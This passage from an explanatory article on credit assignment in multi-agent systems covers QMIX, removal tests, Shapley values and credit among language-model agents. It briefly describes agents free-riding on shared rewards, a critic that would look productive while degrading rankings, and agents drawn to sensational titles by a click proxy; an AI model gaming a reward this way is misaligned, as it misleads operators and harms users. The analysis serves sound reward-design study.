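so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Starting from any set of actions, replace one agent's action at a time with the one it values most. No replacement can lower Q_tot, so the final set must be the best. The mixing network meets the condition because its weights cannot be negative. The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

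Rashid and colleagues show the benefit of this flexibility in a two-step game. The first agent chooses between a game where the reward is always 7 and one where it is 8 if both agents then choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN cannot represent the second game as a sum, so it estimated the best outcome there at 6.51 and chose the first game. QMIX estimated that outcome correctly and received 8. In tests on 14 StarCraft scenarios, QMIX won the most battles on average, while COMA did worse than both VDN and agents that learned independently.

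QMIX is less suited to the phone-and-case example, because module B's best choice depends on what module A shows at the same moment. Suppose two cases draw 0.20 clicks and training samples all four pages equally often. QMIX's closest possible estimate is then about 0.42 clicks for every page with at least one phone. Each module therefore scores the phone higher than the case, and the page again shows two phones. The problem would be solved if module B received A's choice as input before making its own, because B could then score the two items differently depending on what A shows.

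### Removing or freezing one agent in a live test

Critics and mixing networks only estimate G. An operator can measure an agent's contribution on real users by running an A/B test in which one group gets the full system and the other gets the system without that agent. The difference in G between the groups is the agent's average difference reward, with removal as the default action.

The measured effect of removing an agent depends on whether the other agents are retrained. If the operator switches off the likes agent without retraining the others, the main agent loses an input it has learned to use. Watch time may then fall, even if the system would do well without likes after retraining. Retraining the others first takes longer but gives a better idea of whether to keep the agent. To evaluate a new policy for an agent, the operator can instead freeze the agent at its old policy for one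 group and let it use the new one for the other.

Taobao's test of two search engines covered all four combinations of hand-set and separately learned weights, so each engine's contribution can be measured by freezing that engine at its hand-set weights. Learned weights added 3.09 percentage points to total GMV when only main search used them, 0.66 when only in-shop search did, and 3.72 when both did. When the other engine already used learned weights, main search's learned weights therefore added 3.06 points and in-shop search's added 0.63. Each engine's contribution to the total was nearly independent of the other's weights, even though in-shop search's own GMV depended heavily on main search.

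Small contributions are hard to measure because they require large tests. A test needs roughly 16(σ/δ)² users in each group for the usual levels of statistical confidence, where σ is the standard deviation between users and δ is the effect to detect. If the standard deviation of watch time equals its mean, detecting a 1% effect requires 160,000 users per group, and detecting a 0.1% effect requires 16 million. Small shops have too few users for such tests, and even a large platform can run them for only a few agents.

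### Two agents that do the same work

Suppose two nominators find the same good videos. Users watch for 50 minutes a day if the system has at least one of these nominators, and for 40 if it has neither. Removing just one doesn't change watch time, so a test that removes one at a time makes each appear worthless, even though together they add 10 minutes a day.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds when it joins the system over every order in which the agents could join. Two agents can join in only two orders, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains for language-model agents. Here, the nominator that joins first adds 10 minutes and the one that joins second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5 minutes. The values always add up to the difference between the full system and the empty one, which is 10 minutes in this case.

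Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. An operator who wants to cut computing costs can safely remove one nominator. The removal test correctly shows this, while the Shapley value of 5 might discourage it. But it would be a mistake to remove both because each scored 0 when tested separately. After removing one, the operator should retest the other, whose contribution will have risen from 0 to 10.

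Shapley values are better for dividing credit, for instance between two teams that ask for the same budget, but they are less safe as a reward. Suppose a case on its own draws 0.15 clicks, and module A shows a phone. If B also shows a phone, B adds 0.30 when it joins first and 0.05 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.175. If B shows the case, it adds 0.15 in either order. A module rewarded with its Shapley value would therefore choose the second phone and lower G. B faced the same two rewards, 0.175 and 0.15, in the original conflict, when the modules split the phone's clicks equally. *Shapley-Coop* argues that rewards based on Shapley values bring local incentives closer to global goals, but they do not do so in this example.

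Each additional agent also doubles the number of combinations to test. Two agents require four versions of the system, including one with no agents, and ten require 1,024. At 16 million users per version, a full test of ten agents would need more than 16 billion users, so an operator would have to sample a few of the orders in which agents can be added or use a model to estimate the results of most combinations.

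### Contribution alignment

Ranganathan and colleagues propose a measure called *contribution alignment* for systems like MMRF, in which a main agent draws on auxiliary agents. It measures whether the auxiliary agents' contributions "are weighted appropriately and genuinely improve" the main objective. An operator can check both the weighting and the improvement with removal tests.

An agent improves the main objective if watch time falls when the operator removes that agent and retrains the others. The main agent's attention weights are appropriate if they tend to be larger for agents that contribute more. Suppose the average weights are 0.5 for likes, 0.3 for follows and 0.2 for comments. Removing the likes agent lowers watch time by 0.1%, removing the follows agent lowers it by 0.4%, and removing the comments agent raises it by 0.2%. The comments agent therefore reduces watch time, and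 the main agent relies too much on likes and too little on follows.

Average weights can hide differences between users. For example, the main agent may use comments only for people who often write them. The operator can check this by grouping the removal test's results by each user's weight on comments. If the weights are right, removing the comments agent should hurt users with high weights most. Duplicate agents complicate the comparison, because two agents with the same information may share a large weight even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

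Ranganathan and colleagues also suggest measuring robustness separately, in part by testing how the system handles the failure of one agent. An operator can use the same test to measure what that agent contributes, but a large loss immediately after the failure may only show that the main agent has no fallback.

### Credit among language-model agents

In a team of language models, the shared state is often just the written conversation. A program can copy the conversation up to one message, replace that message and let the models continue. COMA had to estimate alternative outcomes because nobody can rewind a StarCraft battle to the same point. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that for teams of language models, the alternative can be run. Language models usually give varying answers, so separating the effect of a message from chance takes several reruns.

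*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses removal to discourage free-riding, in which an agent collects a shared reward for another agent's work. In the two-agent version, the second agent answers again without the first agent's message, and the change in the result determines the first agent's credit. According to the paper, QMIX's condition is hard to justify for language because a message that helps in one context can do harm in another.

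*The Trace Is the State* objects that removing an agent itself introduces a shift. A model trained to improve another agent's draft may do badly without one simply because it has never worked without a draft. Replacing the agent's message with a plausible alternative avoids much of this problem, for the same reason that COMA compares an action with the agent's other actions rather than with no action.

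Other researchers use Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) builds them into the rewards for training language-model agents, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) aims to turn Shapley shares into training signals for multi-agent systems. A team of three has a manageable number of combinations of agents, but the example of the second phone suggests checking that an agent with a higher share also raises the team's result.

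These methods help a recommender only if its operator can score the new list. Rerunning a conversation shows which products the agents would have recommended, but not whether the user would have bought them. The travel system Collab-REC is easier to score because a program can count how many of a traveller's filters each list satisfies. Its three agents form eight combinations, including the empty one, so its designers could calculate each agent's contribution to that score without testing on users.

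The shopping test by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo also allowed this kind of comparison, since the user's next purchase was already known. For randomly chosen users, the critic and the subsequent revision together lowered the ranking score by 0.028. A critic rewarded for the number of faults it found would have appeared productive despite this loss.

### Delayed effects, shared data and a poor G

An agent's effect can appear long after its action, so a week-long test may miss most of it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) addresses part of this problem by treating each action in a sequence as a player and dividing credit for the final outcome among them. The method still requires a record of that outcome and an estimate of what would have followed from other actions. An operator that never records whether users come back cannot use this or any other method to divide credit for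 their return.

Live tests can also understate an agent's contribution when users with and without the agent supply data to the same models. Suppose half of all users get an agent that tries unfamiliar videos. The ranker learns which of those videos are good and then recommends them to everyone, including users without the agent. Watch time rises in both groups, and the difference between them may be close to zero. Training a separate ranker for each group prevents this, but doubles the computation and leaves each ranker with less data.

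The proof at the start also holds for any quantity the engineers substitute for G. Suppose they use clicks, and a sensational title adds five clicks to the page but makes some visitors less likely to return. The difference reward is +5, so every agent has an incentive to choose such titles. If the agents had separate measures, one that optimised watch time might reject the title because viewers soon stop watching, but when all of them are rewarded for clicks, none has a reason to reject it.
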